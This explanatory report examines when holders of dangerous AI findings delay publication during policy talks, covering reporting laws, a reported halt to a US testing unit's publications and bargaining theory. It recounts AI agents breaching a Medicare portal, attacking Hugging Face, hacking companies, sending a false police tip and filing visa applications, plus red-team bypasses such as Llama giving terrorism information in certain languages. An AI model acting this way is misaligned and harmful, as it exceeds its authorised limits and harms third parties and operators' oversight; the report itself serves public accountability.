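# Delaying the publication of dangerous AI findings while policy is being negotiated

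## What is being delayed, by whom, and what the law already requires

Companies, outside specialists and government laboratories test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause grave harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a weapon. They also investigate incidents in which an AI system caused harm or did something its operator had not authorised. Both kinds of work can produce results relevant to rules that governments and companies are still negotiating. Whoever holds the results then has to decide when to publish them, and whether the negotiations should affect the timing.

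Suppose that on 1 March an outside evaluator, under contract to the company that built a model, confirms that the model can break into the control software of water-treatment plants without human help. Two governments will meet to discuss AI six weeks later, on 12 April. The confirmed result is a *finding*. The term covers the results of such tests, called *dangerous-capability evaluations*, and the established facts of an incident. A hunch in February that the model might manage the attack would not have been a finding.

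On 3 March the company phones the maker of the control software and a government office. This is *notification*, which means reporting a finding to a government body or an *affected party*. An affected party is a person or organisation that learns of a risk from the finding and could act on it. The software maker can now start fixing the software, but other researchers, the press and perhaps one of the two delegations still don't know about the finding. *Publication* happens only when the company or the evaluator makes the finding available to everyone.

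Suppose the company plans to publish on 20 April, after the delegations have gone home. This is *deferral*, which means postponing publication of a finding while intending to publish it later. If the company makes no commitment to publish, this is *suppression*. On 10 April an outsider cannot tell which is happening, because the company has said nothing in either case. The company could make the difference clear with a *deferral notice*, in which it publicly states that a finding exists and when it will be published, without revealing its content.

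With *redaction*, the company still publishes in March but leaves out the steps of the attack. Fear that criminals will copy the method is a reason to redact, or to wait until the software maker has a fix ready, but it is not by itself a reason to wait until diplomats have met.

### Who holds findings, and what they might wait for

Developers make most findings first, because their staff run a model before anyone else can. Outside evaluators see only what the developer lets them see, and their contracts may determine whether they can publish without permission. This may be changing. KNBA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to embed third-party evaluators who would report incidents, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.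 Unless these evaluators may also publish, the promise covers only notification.

Governments hold findings too. In the United States, the testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. It was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it review their models (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). The unit therefore learns things about unreleased models that few others know, and it has stopped publishing its research (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

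Some of the negotiations are talks between states, such as the meeting on 12 April or the dialogue on AI between the United States and China. In others, lawmakers and officials bargain over the text of bills and executive orders. Sometimes the bargaining is about disclosure itself. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin sees signs after the November 2026 elections that a very large majority in Congress might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress.

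Companies also negotiate directly with governments. In September 2026 leading AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and signatories were still setting deadlines on 3 December for having an external auditor (the end of the year) and a board committee to review compliance (31 January 2027). The companies in these negotiations also hold most of the findings. Because talks continued after the signing, a developer that had promised to publish "once the talks are over" would have struggled to say when that was.

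### Duties to tell an authority

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that one of its AI agents (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser) has broken out of a test environment, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, a survey of the rules. Companies instead face a mix of state laws, an article of the EU's AI Act and a White House demand from October 2026. Of the state laws, only California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was in force in late 2026.

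| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency |
| New York, RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | Essentially the Californian definition | 72 hours | State authorities |
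| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Essentially the Californian definition | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident" with one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | The federal government; in Anthropic's case also the affected parties and the public |

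The Californian trigger is narrow. SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, those whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, and it recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
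- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The law reserves that phrase for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars of property, through help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control.
- A model deceives its own developer in order to get round monitoring, outside a test that sets out to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

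Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met this definition. The cases they discuss include the OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, a breach OpenAI took a month to report to the Australian government. New York and Illinois will cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to three, but a shorter deadline under the same definition only speeds up reports that hardly anyone has had to make so far.

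The finding of 1 March is far from triggering the 15-day period, because nobody is hurt, nobody has stolen anything, and the model attacked only because the evaluator told it to. Another provision of SB 53 might cover the finding. It requires a large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its *internal* use of a model. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. A six-week delay can fit between two of these summaries.

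Even where the Californian deadline applies, it counts from discovery, which can come long after the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and a deadline that counts from discovery would not have shortened that part of the delay.

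Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets no number of days for reporting a serious incident, and it is disputed which incidents must be reported. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all. The Act defines a serious incident as one that involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property, and Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably involved none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Article 55 covers many events that the American state laws miss if the Commission's reading is correct, but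 it may cover almost as few as they do if the definition is read narrowly.

### The White House demand

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a presidential task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, announced that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that the process "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full and observed that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement cites no statute, and the only instrument it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the AI companies. Clayton later said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would act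 against wrongdoing by AI companies, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. His remark suggests reliance on existing law rather than a new reporting duty.

The task force's demand is nonetheless the only one in the table that mentions the public. It told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", and Anthropic published an account late the same day, though without details of the other government agencies involved. Anthropic may have meant to publish anyway, but the episode suggests that political pressure can get a finding published faster than any of the statutes would.

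The task force is now trying to turn the demand into a procedure. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, or until about mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build the reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. A jailbreak is a user's trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The same account says the task force did not discuss new laws or rules. On 12 November Michael was still reporting progress on national standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

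Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) reports that the task force recommended federal agencies allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic-language account that relays Bloomberg, describes a shift from threatening penalties to offering incentives. The accounts differ on whether the benefit would go to companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, as in the first, or to AI companies themselves, as in the second. If the second is right, what was "not optional" in October seemed closer to voluntary by late November.

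The most detailed federal text is voluntary. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. It officially distinguishes notification from publication by treating coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly as separate steps. It also introduces the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator set. Hoefer points out that an event can qualify even if no one outside the company is harmed, and he thinks the visa applications look much like an example. The definition is far wider than California's.

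It would still miss the finding of 1 March, because the evaluator instructed the attack. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarizes the final practice as sharing details with the public "where appropriate" and "as early as feasible". A developer that thinks a coming summit makes publication inappropriate could wait and still claim to be following the guidance.

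### Duties to publish

SB 53 contains the clearest duty to publish, and its timing depends on when a developer releases a model, not on when it discovers a danger. No later than when it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, the developer must post a transparency report on its website. Much of the report is routine, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its own published safety framework, their results, and how far third-party evaluators took part.

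To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use. Lending it to an evaluator does not count, nor does letting the company's own staff use it. So if the developer in the example has not released its model, it can keep the finding from the public until it does. If it releases the model on 20 March, a summary of the results is due by that day, more than three weeks before the governments meet, provided that the evaluator's test was part of the assessments under the developer's framework. If the model was already on sale when the evaluator made the discovery, no new transparency report is due until the developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

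California also lets a developer redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other law. The published version must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as those same concerns permit, and the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years. Diplomatic timing is not a listed reason, though a developer could argue that national security covers a finding that would weaken the US position in talks with a rival. Even then, the provision would allow the developer only to remove information from the document, not to delay publishing it.

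Another clause limits what a company may say while it waits. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a journalist asks on 10 April whether the model can attack a water plant, the company may decline to answer, but it would risk a violation by answering no. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

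Incident reports and internal-use assessments that developers submit to the state are exempt from California's public-records law, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Officials may pass individual incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, so people negotiating the rules can learn of an incident that the public cannot read about. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they take evidence of serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act, but it does not extend this protection to disclosures to the press.

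All these Californian duties fall on developers. An outside evaluator may report a critical safety incident to the state, as any member of the public may, but SB 53 does not require it to, and its contract may stop it from publishing anything. No instrument in the table sets a publication date for a government testing body, so the officials in charge of it choose the date. The law therefore sets a publication date for the finding of 1 March only if a large developer releases the model or a substantially modified version of it, and even then it requires only a summary. Otherwise the timing of publication is a matter of choice, as is most of the timing of notification when the finding concerns a capability rather than an incident.

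## AI findings that were held back or released late, 2024 to 2026

The law leaves most decisions about when to publish a finding to whoever holds it. Few cases of findings being withheld or released late between October 2024 and November 2026 are public, and several of those came out only because a journalist asked or a participant talked. The closest to a delay for the sake of policy is at CAISI, the US government's testing unit, which reportedly stopped publishing while the White House put a new executive order into effect.

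### The halt to CAISI's public assessments

CAISI could publish quickly when it was free to. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and it had published the result by 1 May. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) summarised the relevant parts for two White House officials. The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI's public reports fit awkwardly with this classified process.

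A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The article, also available from the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources for its account of the instruction. The only official comment came from a White House spokeswoman, who praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

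Later accounts state the halt more firmly without adding much evidence. Budd, a Republican senator writing on 26 June, referred to "reports" and cited the *Journal*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, presents the halt as fact and gives no source. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department on 13 August to justify blocking CAISI's reports, and his footnotes cite the *Journal* and Transformer. Much of the public record therefore seems to go back to one newspaper's unnamed sources. They may well be right, but these three later documents do not independently confirm their account.

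In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Transformer notes that the department gave no explanation. The *Journal*'s sources said the White House had ordered the removal while finishing the executive order. The agreements were not findings, but if the sources are right, officials twice took CAISI's work out of public view because of the same order.

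The sources also described a struggle over who should control testing. Some officials thought the halt showed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others were annoyed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI was telling officials that CAISI should keep its power. The phrase "while the order is implemented" might therefore have been an honest description of a temporary pause, or a polite cover for moving the work to the security agencies permanently. The *Journal* article gives no date for resuming publication.

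#### What CAISI published anyway

The halt was not total. CAISI released two assessments of Chinese models in July, more than a month after the reported instruction.

The first assessment was of GLM-5.2, made by the company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, released it nine days later, on 17 July (NIST, 2026), which is not a long delay.

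CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), released the second assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, but they noted that the simulation had no active defenders.

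The US government published this dangerous-capability finding days before anyone could download the model. An absolute ban on publishing assessments would have prevented that, so either the instruction had an exception for Chinese models, someone relaxed it, or the *Journal*'s sources described it too broadly.

CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 includes American models, mostly for comparison. It reports that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5 of 32 on average. The testers had switched off these models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. CAISI therefore had more alarming results for American models than for Kimi K3, but it gave the American models no separate assessment.

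It is hard to say how much of this the halt caused. In NIST's list of the unit's news up to early June 2026, all the model evaluations under the CAISI name are of DeepSeek's models. The unit ran two joint tests with the British institute when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Those tests took place before the models' release, so presumably with the developers' help. The list may be incomplete, but if CAISI was already publishing little about American models, the halt may have kept fewer reports from the public than one might expect.

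Khanna raised a different omission, citing press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out Communist Party talking points and censorship. The administration's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate the models for both and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether CAISI would test for them in future. The omission was suppression of part of a finding only if CAISI had run the tests and withheld the results, rather than stopped running them.

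#### Whether publication resumed

The Associated Press reported in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research, without attributing the claim to a source. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics of that arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute the unit's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and money.

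"Stopped publishing its research" is too strong if taken literally, given the two July assessments and the incident guidance that NIST issued with other agencies in October. But it fits what NIST's website shows about model assessments since the summer. A copy of NIST's AI news from 15 November lists no model assessment later than the one of Kimi K3, which the institutes updated on 12 August. The list omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, so it could have omitted others. On 24 November the unit's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news. Later assessments may have been published, but there is no sign that they had resumed four months after the Kimi K3 release.

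Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. Transformer also reported that CAISI seemed to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the government took the company's Mythos and Fable models offline. If so, CAISI probably holds findings on American models that the public has never seen. During the same period, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute, but none discovered by CAISI.

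Outsiders cannot tell whether the missing assessments have been delayed or suppressed, because nobody in the government has publicly promised to publish them or even said that they exist. The reported reason sets no end date for the pause either. One part of the order was complete by August, when the White House said it had finalised a framework for testing new models, but publication did not pick up. The agencies must also "develop and maintain" the classified process, which has no natural end, so a pause that lasts until the order is implemented could last as long as the order is in force.

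### The confidential testing framework

On 3 August the White House announced that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The June order had asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

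The White House is withholding its framework for testing AI models, which is a procedure rather than a finding, so publishing it would not reveal how any particular model did. The framework still matters to the public's view of the findings, because CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Without the framework, an outsider can't tell what Astra was tested for, let alone how it did.

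The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House to ask for the document's release. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to get it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the administration in September, but around the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, wrote that it would not produce key documents.

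### The red-teaming report of 2024

NIST had left a set of findings unpublished before, in the last months of the Biden administration. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days *red-teaming* several AI systems, or deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. NIST ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The targets included Llama, Meta's open language model, and Synthesia's avatar generator.

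The researchers found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, The Decoder's summary of a WIRED investigation, gives examples. Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups if the user asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's official framework for AI risks, and participants reportedly found parts of it too vague to use.

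The report was never published, as one participant said on the record in a blog post, an unofficial Williams College publication. The participant noted that it was January 2025, the month of Trump's inauguration, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Several unnamed people told WIRED that NIST had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

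The delay may have other explanations. One anonymous participant suspected resistance to diversity topics, and another theory was that the government now cared more about weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee also said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, so some of the delay may have been unrelated to the election.

Company representatives attended the exercise, so at least some of the affected parties could have learned of the weaknesses that day. Users of those systems did not learn that the study existed until August 2025, when a magazine described it. The report itself was still unpublished. By then the new administration had called for the same kind of testing in its July 2025 action plan. If officials did hold the report back to avoid offending the new administration, they may have misjudged what it would object to.

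### Incidents that companies reported late

The company cases concern incidents, and politics plays no visible part in most of them. OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's breach of the Medicare portal a month after discovering it, and sent the news to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The public knew by 23 September 2026, when Fortune covered the breach. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

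A company has an obvious motive to prefer that explanation to a worse one, but the explanation is at least on the record, which makes it better evidence of a reason than anything known about the CAISI halt. It explains a delay in notification as well as in publication. Accuracy is a fair reason to hold back a final public account for a while, but a much weaker reason not to tell the owner of a breached system that something has happened.

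Google's delay is harder to measure. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Fischer and Presta say that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They do not say whether they count from the day of the hack, the day the outside lab noticed or the day Google found out, so the figure is only a rough measure of how long the public waited. The three companies may have heard much sooner or not at all. Fischer and Presta report no reason for the delay.

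Anthropic's case had the shortest gap of the three between notification and publication. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October, and the public learned of them a day later. That gap does not include however long Anthropic had known about the applications before it told the department.

### How contracts give developers a say

Outside evaluators have no product to protect, but developers decide whether to give them access and can attach conditions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators, who work inside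 the company, could publish. Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators by 8 October, according to one person.

Both companies disputed at least part of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

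The companies' worry is reasonable, because an evaluator who sits among a developer's engineers will see things a rival would want to know, and might work for that rival next. The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But trade secrets and safety evidence can be the same information. How a company trained a model may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the model is dangerous. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

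Reuters also saw a contract, which is firmer evidence than either side's account of the talks. Its language can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause affects when findings are published as well as what is published. The evaluator who confirmed on 1 March that a model could break into water-treatment plants would need consent to publish any part of its report that the contract treats as confidential. If the developer took until 20 April to answer, the two delegations would have met without seeing the finding, even if the developer never refused consent. Outsiders would not know whether its lawyers were slow or it had delayed deliberately because of the meeting. A deadline for the developer's reply would prevent an open-ended delay, but Reuters does not mention one.

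#### The report on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's control over access lengthened the investigation of its attack on Hugging Face before any writing began. After the attack, OpenAI let two AI safety nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, investigate. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' work only on the last visit.

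OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from the report, which came out on 26 August. METR and Redwood said that they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting.

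An evaluator who wants access again has a reason to soften criticism, even with full legal freedom to publish. This pressure leaves no visible redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, the company behind the 2024 red-teaming exercise, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off.

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September 2026, which more than 200 researchers signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the AI companies and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation relates to the problem that METR and Redwood described, but it would be hard to enforce because a developer can stop inviting an evaluator back without explaining why. The White House Accord committed its signatories to independent evaluation but did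 not specify how it should work.

### Why the holders waited

Politics or policy is the reported cause in only the two government cases. The CAISI halt is the stronger example of delay during policy negotiation, because the sources tied it to the implementation of a particular order and the White House was still working out voluntary testing standards at the time. If the sources are right, NIST held back the 2024 report to avoid a quarrel with a new administration. That is a political motive, but NIST was not waiting for any talks to end.

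OpenAI said it stayed silent about the Medicare portal for a month because its investigation was unfinished. Commercial secrecy explains the redactions in the Hugging Face report and the companies' side of the contract dispute. There is no reason on record for Google's delay, or for whatever time Anthropic took before it told the State Department about the visa forms.

No holder has said on the record that it postponed a finding because of a negotiation. Unnamed sources say something close to this about one case, the CAISI halt, but the order had already been signed, and what remained was to carry it out and settle who would be in charge. None of these cases involves a finding known to have been held back until a summit or a vote was over.

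The true number of findings delayed because of negotiations could be higher. A company that quietly held a finding until a summit ended would look to outsiders as if it had just taken that long to write the report. Whoever holds a finding could also give a more respectable reason for the delay, such as accuracy or trade secrets. The record therefore doesn't show that such delays are rare, but people arguing for or against them have almost no documented examples to learn from.

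| Finding | When the holder knew | When authorities or affected parties learned | When the public learned | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's unpublished model assessments | Probably from June 2026 onwards | Not known | No sign of publication by 24 November 2026; assessments of two Chinese models came out on 17 and 23 July | Implementation of an executive order (unnamed sources) |
| 139 ways round AI safeguards (NIST exercise) | October 2024 | October 2024, for companies with people at the exercise | August 2025, through WIRED; the report itself never came out | Avoiding a clash with the incoming administration (unnamed sources) |
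| OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal | About a month before it told the government | About a month after discovery | By 23 September 2026 | Unfinished internal investigation |
| Gemini's hacks of three companies | Not stated | Not stated | After nearly two months, when a newspaper asked | None |
| Anthropic model's 20 visa applications | By 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | None |
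| METR and Redwood's findings on the Hugging Face attack | During their visits to OpenAI, after the July 2026 attack | OpenAI commented on the report before publication | 26 August 2026, with redactions | Confidential company information (for the redactions) |

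## The case for waiting until negotiations end

The case for waiting must rest mostly on theory, because almost no one is on record as delaying an AI finding for the sake of negotiations. It has to draw on research by economists and political scientists into how publicity changes bargaining, when governments share secrets, and why they so rarely agree to limit weapons. Some officials and commentators apply similar ideas to AI, but they defend secrecy or confidentiality in general, not a delay that ends when negotiations do.

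The case is strongest if the defender concedes at the outset that notification should not wait. In the water-plant example, the software maker still hears of the weakness on 3 March, and only publication waits until 20 April, eight days after the two governments meet. The defender then has to show that publishing in March would do some harm that publishing on 20 April would not.

### Negotiators who play to an audience

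Stasavage (2004), in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, uses game theory to compare negotiations that the public can watch with negotiations behind closed doors. He accepts that openness helps the public hold officials to account, but he also finds a cost, which arises in four steps:

1. A representative bargains for a public that does not know whether she shares its aims.
2. She knows more than the public does about how much the other side will concede, so she can tell when a moderate demand is the best one.
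3. The public sees what she demands. If the demand is moderate, people cannot tell whether she is being realistic or selling them out.
4. A loyal representative who wants to keep the public's trust therefore demands more than she thinks wise, and the talks may fail over a demand she made for show.

When negotiations are held in private, the public sees only the result, so a representative has less to gain from posturing and can act on what she knows. But the public also doesn't notice if she is disloyal.

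Fingleton and Raith get a similar result in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, from doubts about a negotiator's skill instead of his loyalty. In their model, the people who send a negotiator don't know how well he can read the other side. If they watch the whole process, an unskilled negotiator tries to look skilled by bargaining more aggressively than he would in private.

Suppose that at the meeting on 12 April the two delegations are close to agreeing to warn each other of AI incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the United States and China to focus on such incidents, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The water-plant finding would make that threshold look careless, because the model can attack a plant but nobody has yet been hurt. A delegate who believes the other side will accept nothing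 broader might then be afraid to agree to it.

Talks between the two countries may have little room for this hardening. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the countries' September 2026 summit might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. If he is right, even a little posturing could prevent whatever agreement was within reach.

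The trouble with this argument is that both models are about whether the public can see the negotiations, which can stay private even if the finding is published. The governments could let the company publish in March and still meet in private in April. People at home would then judge the agreement by its text, and they would judge it better if they knew what the AI model can do.

A defender of delay can reply that real talks are never fully closed, because delegates brief journalists and drafts leak, and a frightening finding makes people more interested in both. This seems right, so publication could cause some posturing even when the meetings are private. But that is also a reason to control the briefings and leaks, which would deal with the posturing without withholding anything about water plants from the public.

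It's also unclear whether a tougher negotiator does worse. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* presents a rival model in which one negotiator represents a group that must approve any final deal. If the talks are open, the group can also call them off after seeing an offer rejected. Rejecting an offer becomes more attractive to the other side because of what the group learns from watching, but less attractive because the group might walk away. The second effect is larger, so the other side rejects fewer offers and the group's negotiator can be more aggressive.

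An attentive public might wreck a deal or help negotiators get a better one. A better deal is probably most likely where a legislature can really stop the talks and the other side has no attentive public of its own. It is also unclear whether the public would push delegates toward compromise or away from it. People who have just read that an AI model can break into water plants may be angrier with a delegate who comes home with nothing than with one who compromised.

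### Facts that governments share only in confidence

A second argument is about the supply of information. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), ask why governments so often keep quiet when they know an international rule has been broken. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to stop the programme, but did not go public.

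Their explanation is that such a government faces a *disclosure dilemma*. Revealing what it knows would bring an *incrimination benefit* by helping to get a violator punished or to clear the government itself or a friend. But if the information is public, some people will change their behaviour in ways that hurt whoever revealed it, a harm Carnegie and Carson call an *adaptation cost*. When the Kennedy administration published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, it gained support at home and put pressure on Moscow. But according to a CIA memorandum of March 1963, the Soviets would as a result "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

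In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its shipyards' costs, saying that competitors would benefit. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding evidence against itself. Outsiders face the same uncertainty when an AI developer cites trade secrets to withhold an evaluator's report.

Carnegie and Carson think that a government usually fails to convince others if it publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details, because other governments have nothing to check and know that it has an interest in the outcome. Their solution is for the government to give the details to an international organisation that can keep them secret, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The organisation's experts compare the details with other evidence and reject any that are unreliable. The organisation then publishes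 its own conclusions, which other governments believe because it has less at stake.

Defenders of waiting can argue that negotiators need facts about dangerous models that only developers and a few governments have. Those developers and governments will share the facts only if they trust the recipients to keep them private. If findings appear in the press during the talks, they will trust the recipients less and share less.

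Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group comes closest to this view in the current debate. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents to each other. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. He was talking about messages between the governments and did not say that anyone should delay publishing a finding.

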